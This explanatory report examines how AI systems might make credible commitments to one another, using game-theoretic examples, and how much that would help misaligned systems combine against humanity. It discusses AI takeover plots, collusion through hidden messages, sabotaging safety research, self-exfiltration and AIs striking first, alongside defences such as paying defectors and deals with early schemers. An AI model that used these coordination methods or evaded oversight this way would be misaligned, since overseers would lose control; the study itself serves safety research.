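AI systems might be able to form some of the coalitions that distrust keeps people from forming, because software can make promises believable in ways people can't. For example, a program's owner can publish the code that determines whether it will cheat, while a person can't show a business partner the part of their brain that makes that decision.

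Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys how AI systems might bind themselves and sets three standards. A mechanism should suit many kinds of promise, work with whatever AI designs developers end up using, and take fewer resources than the cooperation is worth. None of the candidates clearly meets all three. They also address different causes of failure. Most make promises enforceable and a few reveal private information, but hardly any settle how the parties should divide the gains.

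### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before acting.

In the earlier example, two partners gain 3 each if both work and 1 each if both shirk, while a lone shirker gains 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, work. Otherwise, shirk." The programs match, so both partners work and gain 3. If one partner submits a program with different text, the other's program shirks, and the partner who switched gets 1 by shirking or 0 by working. Neither partner can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

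This works in a single round, without a court or threat of later punishment, because the program that makes the promise also carries it out. But the players must know that the program they read is the one that will run. Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space would make both programs shirk. A more flexible program could respond to how the other would behave rather than to its text. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

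Partners who can solve the commitment problem by reading each other's programs can still fail to cooperate because they disagree over terms. Suppose a program gives the partners different roles, so that A always works and B works four times in five. A then gains 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and B gains 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. If both submit this program, neither can do better by switching, so it is an equilibrium too. But if A submits the equal version and B the lopsided one, the programs don't match, so both shirk and each gets 1.

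### Revealing a secret on condition

Private information can prevent a deal even when every promise is enforceable. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* describes a "mock fight", in which two sides skip the fighting and divide the prize according to their chances of winning. The mock fight fails if either side suspects the other of bluffing.

Suppose A believes it has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against B. B has a secret weapon that reduces A's true chance to 0.3, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will refuse any share below 0.5, and B will refuse to give A more than 0.4, so no split is acceptable to both. Revealing the weapon would spoil its advantage, as revealing Japan's war plan would have in 1904.

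A conditional commitment, which binds one party only if the other is bound in a matching way, can solve this problem. B's program could reveal the weapon to A's program on condition that A's program is bound to use the information only for setting the shares. The programs would then agree on a share for A between 0.2 and 0.4. To keep the weapon secret, the two sides could run both programs in a sealed environment that releases only the result. People could also use this arrangement by having programs negotiate for them.

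The arrangement still works only if both sides accept the verdict, which is an enforcement problem, and if A can check that the weapon is real. A bank balance is easy to prove, but it may be impossible to prove how long somebody would hold out in a war.

### Delegates, deposits and arbitrators

An AI system could hand its part of a deal to a successor built to carry it out. Company owners sometimes do something similar. To discourage a price war, an owner can appoint a manager whose job is to keep the firm in the market regardless of profit, so that rivals expect it to fight rather than leave.

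Delegation could solve the problem of the declining state. B attacked because A could not promise to keep giving it 0.65 a period after growing stronger. If A irrevocably handed its resources to a delegate bound to give B that share, B would have no reason to attack. But B would need to verify the delegate's goals, and Leskelä points out that a delegate as complex as its maker may be just as hard to verify. A could train the delegate openly for this one bargain, but carrying out the bargain in a complicated world may require a more capable system than B could check.

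A very simple device is easier to verify. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with almost no human involvement, though the Soviet government told outsiders little about it, which made it less useful as a deterrent. Simple devices cannot represent a complicated contract, and they can misfire in situations their designers did not foresee.

Software can also hold the parties' money. Suppose the two partners each lock a deposit of 2.5 in a program that neither controls, and the program returns a deposit only to a partner who worked. This removes the temptation to shirk, just as binding payments of the same size did in the earlier example. Cryptography can stop anyone from altering the rules or secretly changing a sealed bid, but it cannot verify that a partner sent its best engineers. Deposits therefore cannot enforce the vague promises that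 courts also struggle with.

For promises of that sort, Leskelä considers an arbitrator, a far more capable system that the parties build together so that none of them can secretly bias it. It would judge whether a party meant to keep its word, without needing to punish anyone. The gap in capability might have to be very large, because even simple nervous systems are hard to understand. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and people still cannot fully explain how its nervous system works after years of study. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on each system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to keep growing as the parties improved, which could take more resources than cooperation would gain them. However, the parties might need it only in the unstable early period.

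A network of trust could reduce the amount of verification needed. Suppose A can inspect B because they share components, and B knows C from past dealings. A and C can then make an agreement through B, even though they could not have verified each other directly.

Like people, AI systems can use reputation to make their promises credible, but for both it is less reliable when the stakes rise over time. A system that plans far ahead will keep its promises while the stakes are low, whatever it intends to do later, so its good behaviour in small deals is weak evidence of how it will behave in large ones.

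### Merging values

Two AI systems could also merge. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares trading with merging for two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and employees working in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems, which could create a third system to act for both. Leskelä cites Dai's later posts, from 2009 and 2019, for the idea that such systems could form reliable alliances by combining their utility functions, which score how good each outcome is for them.

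Once two AI systems have handed over everything they own to a shared successor, neither can break the deal. That would remove commitment problems between them, but they would still have to negotiate the successor's goal, and an obvious compromise can turn out badly.

Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and they have 100 tonnes of steel. They build a successor that gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Every tonne scores higher as paperclips, so the successor makes only paperclips and B gets nothing. A lottery would fix this. The successor would pursue only A's goal with probability 0.6 and only B's otherwise, so on average A would get 60 tonnes and B would get 40. Unlike the loser in the holy city, the loser of this draw could not go to war over the result, because it would no longer have an army.

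The weights also mean nothing without a common scale. If A's scores run from 0 to 1,000 and B's from 0 to 1, adding them would leave B's goal with almost no influence. Choosing the scale therefore amounts to bargaining over how much influence each side gets, and each side has reason to exaggerate how much it cares.

Merging helps more with the problem of private information. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) gives the example of a monopolist that doesn't know how much each customer would pay. Customers have reason to understate the amount, so the monopolist sets a price that some of them won't pay, and both sides lose sales that would have benefited them. Copies of one AI system with the same values could ask each other and get honest answers. In a reply, Rohin Shah noted that some costs would remain, because different copies would know different things and a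 large plan is hard to communicate even among those who agree on it. Dai thought these costs were much smaller.

Honesty among copies does not help two systems that have not yet merged. Each wants a large weight in the successor's goal, so each has reason to overstate what it could achieve alone. They must also check that the successor has the agreed goal. Neither will want to hand over its resources first, just as neither side wants to disarm first after a civil war, though software that transfers both sides' assets at the same time could make this step safer.

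### Dividing the gains or enforcing the deal?

How much these mechanisms would help depends partly on whether making commitments or dividing the benefits is the larger obstacle to cooperation, and people who study cooperation among AI systems disagree about that. Some think the larger obstacle for humans is dividing the benefits, as when children fight over a toy or married couples argue about who should do the dishes. On this view, AI systems will cooperate better than people only if they are also better at bargaining.

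Others think enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, office politics and the red tape meant to control both. Everyone in the company might prefer an agreement to stop all this, but nobody could enforce it. Similarly, academics may focus on publishing papers instead of on the most important questions because universities can reward the number of papers more easily than the importance of the work.

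The two sides also disagree about war. Two countries that agree on who would probably win may still fight if the stronger one can't commit to a peaceful settlement. Suppose both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save $2 trillion in total by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with A taking over B on nine of the ten faces. But A could still invade if it lost the roll. B's overall chance of staying independent would then be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, compared with 10 percent if it simply fought. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but once A ruled B, it could take the compensation back.

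The argument for enforcement holds for the die, but one example doesn't show that enforcement is the usual obstacle. The company and university examples are weak evidence that it is, because those organisations waste effort but do not break up. The human record also varies by field. Security guarantees seem to have decided many civil war negotiations, whereas in the case studies of cartels, bargaining problems did more damage than cheating.

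If AI systems could enforce any deal, disputes over how to divide the gains would probably cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Systems that could read their own goals precisely might use a formula to divide the gains, but they would have to agree on the formula. Suppose a project is worth 1, and A could earn 0.5 alone and B 0.3. Splitting the surplus equally gives A 0.6, while dividing the whole in proportion to what each could earn alone gives A 0.625. Both rules look fair, but A will prefer the second and B the first.

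### Can AI systems verify each other?

Most of these mechanisms require one system to understand another. Early writers on AI safety often imagined systems with compact, readable designs and explicit goals, but developers have built large neural networks. A neural network consists of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network performs well. Even with a copy of these numbers, predicting what the network will do is hard, much like predicting a person's behaviour from a brain scan.

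Two networks can easily be checked for being identical by comparing their files. But partners in a negotiation nearly always receive different information, which can make even identical networks act differently. Someone could also test a copy of a network to see whether it keeps its promises, though the tests may miss the situation that matters.

AI systems with different owners would also need the owners' permission to inspect each other. A company has commercial reasons to keep its model secret from competitors, even if it has excellent tools for examining that model.

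AI systems might even be worse than people at judging one another's honesty. Leskelä notes that humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted to social life, while separately trained systems may have very little in common. It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would help more with detecting deception or with deceiving.

These difficulties may not last. Systems could make more deals if others could read them, so they have a reason to redesign themselves or their successors to be easier to read. Leskelä therefore describes a possible sequence where early systems are poor at commitment despite being superhuman in other ways, and later ones become good at it. Even then, reading a system's new code would not reveal anything it had started before the redesign. Commitment would probably also remain easier between some systems than others, depending on their designs and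 histories.

### When both sides lock in

Stronger commitments can also prevent deals. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Alice and Bob choose the programs that will bargain for them, and either can commit to a demand beforehand. If Alice commits to demanding 50 percent of a resource and Bob commits to demanding 70 percent, the demands exceed the whole resource and neither program can give way. Each program then does what it would do without a deal, which may be to fight.

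A hypothetical example shows why sensible agents might take this risk. Suppose that 100 units are at stake, and each side can either lock in a demand for 70 or wait. If both wait, each gets 50. If only one locks in, the other accepts the remaining 30. If both lock in, they fight and end up with 10 each.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will lock in with probability q. Locking in is then worth 70(1 − q) + 10q to her, and waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 30q. The two are equal at q = 0.5, and she does better by locking in if q is lower. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side locks in half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and get 40 each on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit. The outcome can be worse if they misjudge each other, which the 2026 model allows. If each thinks the other has only a 20 percent chance of locking in, both lock in and a fight is certain.

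This failure is a disagreement over terms. Neither side breaks a promise, so it belongs in neither the broad nor the narrow count. Perfect enforcement makes the disagreement worse by holding both sides to their demands.

The danger arises when commitments are quick to make but slow to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of what they are dividing, before learning that the other has done the same. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two clash, but a system known to back down invites high demands, so both may prefer to stay rigid. One system could also refuse to receive news of the other's commitments until it has made its own, so that the other gains nothing by moving first, but this fails if both systems do it.

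Less rigid commitments would limit the damage. A reply to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two sides that each insist on 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for each point its own share falls below 51. If they begin with 50 each, both end up with 47, because 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. This wastes 6 percent of the resource instead of most of it.

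Leskelä argues that threats may be harder to make credible than offers of cooperation, because verification often needs the other side's help. A partner who expects to gain from a deal will help check that it is binding, but the target of a threat can refuse to look. Simple automatic devices, however, are well suited to threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One proposal is to reduce the harm done when demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2022, is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The parties do not have to agree on a fair division first.

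A renegotiation program is one example. It makes the same demands as before, but if the two sides' demands clash and the other side has a similar program, it proposes an outcome less destructive than fighting and accepts it if the proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version that leaves neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded. If Alice demands 50 out of 100 and Bob demands 70, Alice would get at least 30 and Bob at least 50.

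A surrogate goal works differently. Suppose A fears threats against its factories. It adopts an extra goal of preserving a digital token, and cares about the token enough to give in to threats against it as readily as to threats against the factories. B can then threaten the token and expect the same concessions. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses the token but keeps its factories.

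However, making conflict less damaging can tempt the parties to demand more. In the example with 100 units, suppose a clash between two demands for 70 now leaves each side with 30 instead of 10. If both still lock in half the time, their average rises from 40 to 45. But locking in is now free of risk, because it brings 70 instead of 50 if the other side waits, and 30 either way if the other side locks in. If both therefore lock in every time, they get 30 each, which is less than the 40 they averaged before.

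The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists this as an open problem. A party may agree to take part only if that will not lead the other party to demand more, and it is not yet clear how to guarantee this. One possible safeguard is to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something real to lose.

The parties may also want different improvements. Macé (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarises a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found that agents sufficiently transparent to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. In their approach, each side offers a set of improvements it would accept, which addresses the problem of choosing between them. The result relies on assumptions about what the parties believe and can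 verify, which the centre still wants to test or relax.

### What exists today

The mechanisms closest to practical use do not require anyone to understand a neural network.

| Mechanism | Cause of failure it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Commitment problem | Works for short programs, but not for predicting a large neural network |
| Conditional disclosure | Private information | Cryptography can prove some simple facts, but not strength or resolve in general |
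| Bound successor | Commitment problem, including shifts in power | Companies deploy AI agents with written instructions, which the agents do not always follow |
| Deposits and automatic payments | Commitment problem | In use for digital assets, where software can check whether a condition is met |
| Arbitrator that judges intentions | Commitment problem and some private information | Does not exist |
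| Value merging | Commitment problem, and private information after the merger | Does not exist in the sense Dai meant |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Cost of disagreement over terms | Mostly theory |

Developers routinely merge AI models by combining their numerical weights. This can blend two models' skills, but it is not a negotiated compromise between two goals, and nobody can yet infer a model's goals from its weights well enough to check such a compromise.

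Current models are also mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial background material, though the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that they help with some parts of the research. Automatic payments worked in the experiments with AI agents because of monitoring, which partners outside a laboratory would have to arrange themselves.

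## How much would better commitment help AI systems combine against humanity?

Better commitment can prevent only the coalition failures caused by commitment problems, so any estimate of its effect has to start with the percentage of failures that have this cause. For each kind of coalition, the table gives the lowest and highest percentages that the evidence can support. A dagger marks a figure based on judgement rather than a count of cases.

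| Kind of failure | Narrow count (%) | Broad count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An alliance between two states ends early | 10†–30† | 49–76 |
| A partner leaves a wartime coalition | 5†–40† | 10†–80† |
| Civil war talks fail | 20†–44 | 30†–56 |
| A cartel breaks up | 5†–20† | 7†–52 |
| A coalition government ends early | 5†–20† | 10†–43 |
| A business alliance or joint venture dissolves | 5†–30† | 10†–50† |

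Only six of the 24 figures come from counts, and four of those (44, 56, 52 and 43) are upper limits. The narrow range for alliances depends on the assumption that both members still wanted the treaty in 20 to 40 percent of violations. The 40 percent for wartime coalitions is lower than the share of early withdrawals from Iraq made by the same leaders who had sent the troops, because some of those leaders had promised only a limited stay. The 56 percent for civil wars comes from the five broken settlements among Walter's nine failed negotiations. The 30 percent comes from the estimated effect of real peacekeepers.

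Averaging the rows would not give a share for coalitions in general, because the rows count different things. For example, the Iraq coalition continued after individual countries withdrew, whereas a cartel that breaks up no longer exists. Laboratory games have no row because their designers exclude most other causes of failure, but they help with the next step.

### From a share of failures to a success rate

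Suppose a fraction F of coalitions fail, commitment problems cause a share s of those failures, and a new mechanism prevents a fraction e of that share. The mechanism then saves F × s × e of all coalitions, and the success rate rises from 1 − F to 1 − F(1 − s × e). Success here means only that the coalition holds together, and a coalition against humanity that did so could still lose.

This estimate sets F, the failure rate, at one-third, which is the share of alliances that states violated when a war invoked them, according to *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*. It sets e, the share of commitment failures that the mechanism prevents, at 0.8, which is about what binding payments achieved in Tewolde and colleagues' games. About 33 of every 100 coalitions then fail without the mechanism. If s, the share of failures due to commitment problems, is 0.25, about 8 of the 33 fail for that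 reason. The mechanism saves nearly 7 of them, raising the success rate from 67 to 73 percent. If s is 0.6, the mechanism saves 16 and the success rate rises to 83 percent. A share of 0.6 is high, since only the broad ranges for alliances and wartime coalitions reach it.

The result depends on e as much as on s, and e varied enormously in the experiments with AI agents.

| If the mechanism works as well as | s = 0.25 | s = 0.6 |
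|---|---|---|
| Binding payments in simple games (e = 0.8) | 73% | 83% |
| Automatic transfers in the board game (e = 0.46) | 71% | 76% |
| Contracts that the researchers only described in a prompt (e = 0.08) | 67% | 68% |

The value of F is a stand-in. Every failure in that sample of alliances is a broken treaty, so s for the sample is close to 1 on the broad count. With that s, the formula would give 93 percent. It is safer to take F and s from the same cases where possible. In Walter's 17 civil war negotiations, a mechanism that saved four of the five broken settlements would have raised the success rate from 47 to 71 percent. That gain is much bigger than in the first example, mainly because these coalitions failed so often to begin with.

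The formula overstates the gain because a coalition saved from a commitment failure can still fail for another reason. With s at 0.6, 20 of every 100 coalitions fail over commitment, and about 13 of the other 80, or one in six, fail for other reasons. If the 16 rescued coalitions fail at that same rate, only about 13 of them succeed, and the overall success rate rises to 80 percent instead of 83. With s at 0.25, it rises to 72 percent instead of 73. The correction is larger if partners who cheat also tend to have drifting aims, as the alliance record suggests. Stronger enforcement can also make partners bargain harder over shares.

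The formula can also understate the effect, because it ignores coalitions that never form because of distrust. Suppose 100 coalitions form today and 67 succeed. If a new mechanism lets another 50 form and raises the success rate for all 150 to 73 percent, about 110 succeed. The success rate rises by about a tenth, while the number of successful coalitions rises by nearly two-thirds. For people worried about plots by AI systems, the number of successes matters more than the rate.

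### When one defector is enough

Small gains in reliability matter more in a large coalition if every member has to keep its commitment. Suppose a plot needs ten AI systems, and any one of them can ruin it by refusing to act or by warning people. If each system has a 90 percent chance of keeping its commitment, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If each has a 98 percent chance, it rises to 82 percent.

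Going from 90 to 98 percent means preventing four-fifths of all defections, which a commitment mechanism with e = 0.8 can do only if every defection results from a commitment problem. Applying the formula to each member gives a smaller improvement when some members defect for other reasons.

| Share of defections due to commitment problems | Reliability of each member | Chance that all ten hold |
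|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 90% | 35% |
| 25% | 92% | 43% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 59% |
| 100% | 98% | 82% |

The result depends on how much the plot needs each member. If any eight of the ten are enough, the plot already has a 93 percent chance of holding together when each member is 90 percent reliable, so better commitment adds little. But two spare members don't help a plot that relies on secrecy, because a single member who talks can expose it.

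The assumption that members decide independently is also doubtful. Ten copies of one model may reason so alike that they all stay or all defect. The chance that they all stay is then close to 90 percent however many there are, as it is for a single member. Commitment mechanisms would therefore help a plot among copies less than a plot among systems from ten different developers.

### How far the human record transfers

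A secret cartel is probably the closest human parallel to a plot among AI systems. Like cartel members, the plotters could not enforce their agreement in court, and the authorities would have good reason to reward whoever confessed. Counted broadly, commitment problems account for 7 to 52 percent of cartel failures, but there are reasons to expect a higher share among AI systems.

A firm that leaves a cartel can usually survive the return to competition, but a misaligned AI system that refuses to join a plot may face retraining, or replacement by a successor with different goals. Suppose two such systems could each secure 0.05 of what is at stake alone, and 0.6 together. Both would gain from cooperating if the first received any share between 0.05 and 0.55 and the second received the rest of the 0.6. Because this range is so wide, a strict conflict of interest is unlikely even if the systems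 have different goals. Most of the remaining failures would come from distrust, haggling, mistakes or discovery.

AI systems combining against humanity would also be competing for a prize that comes only once. Cartel members deal with each other repeatedly, so a member that cheats can be punished later. Once people had lost control, the strongest AI system could turn on the others, and they might have no later chance to punish it. This makes the situation more like disarming after a civil war, where commitment problems account for a larger share of failures.

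Making promises more credible would not protect a coalition of AI systems from discovery by outsiders, which broke up many of the modern cartels. It may even make discovery more likely, since inspecting a partner's code or locking up a deposit leaves traces.

### Why misaligned systems might side with each other

These estimates assume that AI systems would want to combine against people. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, describes how they could learn to act together without a government. They might begin with labor strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they could vote on joint decisions, pay for a police force to protect them and eventually tax one another. Cryptocurrency would let them hold shared funds, and cyberattacks would let them punish members that did not comply. Each step would give the systems practice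 in relying on each other. The early steps would also be visible, so people would have time to react.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems would combine even if they were as hostile to each other as to people. It responds to the proposal that developers play such systems off against each other, for instance by having one supervise another. The essay first sets out the usual objections to this proposal, which are that advanced systems could read each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating.

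The essay accepts these objections but considers them unnecessary. Oligarchs who fear each other still exploit the rest of the population together, and rival empires with a history of bloodshed still divided up other people's land. The essay's explanation is that the powerful talk to each other more often than they talk to the weak, and understand each other better.

In its main example, a tribe's envoy tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by making each a fair offer of help against its rival. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet the envoy. One of them hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, and the rival grows suspicious and becomes harder to trap. Once the scheme is common knowledge, the rival makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two powers divide the territory.

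The essay explains well how the strong reach agreements, but it says less about why they keep them. Frequent meetings help two empires agree on a border, but don't stop either from crossing it later. History is also more mixed than the essay suggests. In eighteenth-century North America, Britain and France each fought alongside Native American allies against the other.

One reader replied that misaligned systems would naturally be rivals, whereas systems that were at least partly aligned would have human interests as a natural point of agreement. The reader expected the partly aligned systems to form a coalition with people, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and the misaligned systems to form a weaker one in response. This argument requires some partly aligned systems to exist, which the essay's scenario does not guarantee. Even a coalition of enemies can do damage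 before it falls apart. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, less than two years before Germany attacked the Soviet Union.

### Bidding for a defector

People could try to break up a plot by making one of its members a better offer. This idea came up in July 2025, when Kokotajlo, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin was criticising a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems take over the world.

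In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden argued that AI systems with entirely separate histories might all turn out misaligned, overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with a group of people. Any one faction that sided with people could inform on the rest. People can also make offers openly and back them with legal institutions they are committed to upholding. The plotters plan to lie and break the law, which gives their partners reason to doubt their promises. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law.

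A simple example shows how commitment mechanisms would affect such an offer. Suppose ten systems plan to share a prize of 100 equally, and the plot has an even chance of success. Each member can expect 5 if it is sure that its partners will honour the division. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that they will, staying is worth 3. If it also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people will pay an informer what they promise, an offer above 6 will win it over.

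If the plotting AI systems find a mechanism that raises their trust in each other to 98 percent, staying is worth 4.9, and people must offer more than 9.8 to win a defector, almost two-thirds more than before. People could bring that back down to 6 by raising the systems' trust in human promises to about 82 percent.

The offer needed to break a plot also depends on how many members it has. With only two members, each can expect half the prize, so at the original levels of trust people would have to offer more than 30. A smaller offer can break a larger plot because each member's share is smaller and people need to win over only one of them.

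Finnveden supported making such offers but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover. AI systems would probably find ways to communicate no matter what people did. They might also avoid relying on promises by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, much as states that end a war keep their armies. He said he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if someone could show that such an arrangement was very difficult.

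Davidson answered that people too could arrange a balance of power, and could also use the law. Finnveden thought this would be hard without a government's support, because a few individuals cannot grant AI systems legal rights that others are unlikely to reverse, or give them the means to seriously penalize people who break a deal.

The two also disagreed about how much people would have to give. A system with diminishing returns to resources, meaning that each extra unit matters less to it than the last, might be content with a small fraction of what is at stake. Suppose 1 percent of the resources would give it 90 percent of its maximum satisfaction. Even if it had a 40 percent chance of taking everything, it would prefer an offer of that 1 percent as long as it thought people were more than 44 percent likely to deliver. A system with the same chance that valued every unit equally would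 want at least 40 percent of everything, and more if it doubted that people would deliver.

Finnveden thought people probably would not offer that much, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson pointed out that only a few people need to agree to a payment. But he accepted that it would be much harder for them to credibly promise a large fraction of all future resources, and that highly capable AI systems would eventually become good at making useful deals, while people might not.

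An informer is useful only if people can tell whether it is telling the truth. Finnveden expected that at some level of capability people would no longer be able to judge which faction was misaligned, because they could not get the relevant facts or the arguments would be too complicated to check. Davidson thought some evidence might remain easy to understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. The plotters could respond by choosing only plans that are hard to explain to people, but they would then have fewer plans to choose from.

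Kokotajlo raised the possibility that people might not realise they need to bid in the first place. In his scenario, the leading American company's AI systems have already convinced the government that they are aligned, and they are better than any human at politics and persuasion. Power is also so concentrated in two groups of AI systems, one American and one Chinese, that a deal between them is enough to cut everyone else out. A plot with only two members takes the largest bid to break.

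### Deals with early systems

Offers to AI systems are more promising if people make them before any system is strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned systems with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system expects its developer to replace it soon. It can help people guard against its successors, or it can help its successors take over and hope they reward it.

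The second choice has an unusual commitment problem, because a successor that does not yet exist cannot promise anything, and once it has won, it has no obvious reason to reward the early system. The early system could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so secretly and solve a problem that its developers had failed to solve. The successor might also happen to share its goals. People have an advantage over the successor because they can already negotiate with the early system.

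An early AI system should accept a much smaller offer than a later one. If an early system has a 1 percent chance of taking everything and believes people are 50 percent likely to keep their promise, it should accept any offer above 2 percent of the total, even if it values every unit equally. A later system with the same belief but a 40 percent chance of taking everything would need more than 80 percent.

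In return, the early system might demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal the signals that AI systems use to collude, which would directly weaken later plots. The company would pay by donating to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests, since AI systems are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal.

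Redwood Research applies Fearon's three explanations for war to deals between humans and AI systems, and concludes that the main obstacle is getting AI systems to believe human promises. A company can offer more to make up for doubt, but an implausibly large offer may look like a trick. Training AI systems on invented facts also makes developers harder to believe, because a system that knows about this may suspect that the deal is invented too. Paying promptly for small, easily checked services would help developers build a record of keeping their promises.

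A deal also needs enough time. If capabilities jump, a company may go from a system it can control without a deal to one it cannot afford to pay.

### Bargains between AI systems and people

Goldstein instead asks whether people can believe promises made by AI systems. He considers systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals, because far more powerful systems would have no need to bargain with people.

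People are losing power relative to AI systems, like the weakening state in Fearon's model. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. If AI systems foresee that people will attack while people still can, the systems have a reason to act first.

Some of the most important concessions would themselves shift power, toward humans if an AI system accepts an off-switch and toward the AI system if it wins the right to improve itself. Goldstein argues that there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat. This may be too pessimistic, since Fearon found that a series of small enough concessions need not lead to war. But keeping the concessions small enough would require people to measure each step accurately, and Goldstein gives several reasons to think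 they will struggle to measure what AI systems can do.

Poor measurement could also stop people from making an offer at all. Goldstein notes that many people doubt AI systems could ever be real agents, and may assume that victory over them is certain. Anyone who believes that sees no point in making concessions for peace.

If war began, the two sides might also be unable to limit it. Goldstein uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies get that confidence from boundaries both sides recognise, such as a coastline, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the taboo on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no civilians or territory of their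 own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Two AI systems would have much more in common, so the same reasoning suggests that they could find mutual limits more easily than either could with people.

The effect of better commitment therefore depends on who can use it. A mechanism that worked equally well between AI systems and people would make plots more reliable, but it would also make peace with people more attractive and defectors easier to win over. The dangerous case is when AI systems can verify each other but not people. This could happen if AI systems can read each other's code, because people have no code to show. Legal institutions and escrow accounts favour people, at least while people control the courts and the banks.

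Goldstein proposes several ways to make AI systems less likely to combine against humanity. Giving them property and contract rights would let them trade with people and so give them something to lose in a war. Political rights within existing countries might lead them to identify with those countries instead of with each other. He also suggests building AI systems with a wide range of architectures, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. Varied designs should also make it harder for AI systems to read each other's code, but people would have to develop separate tools for inspecting each design.
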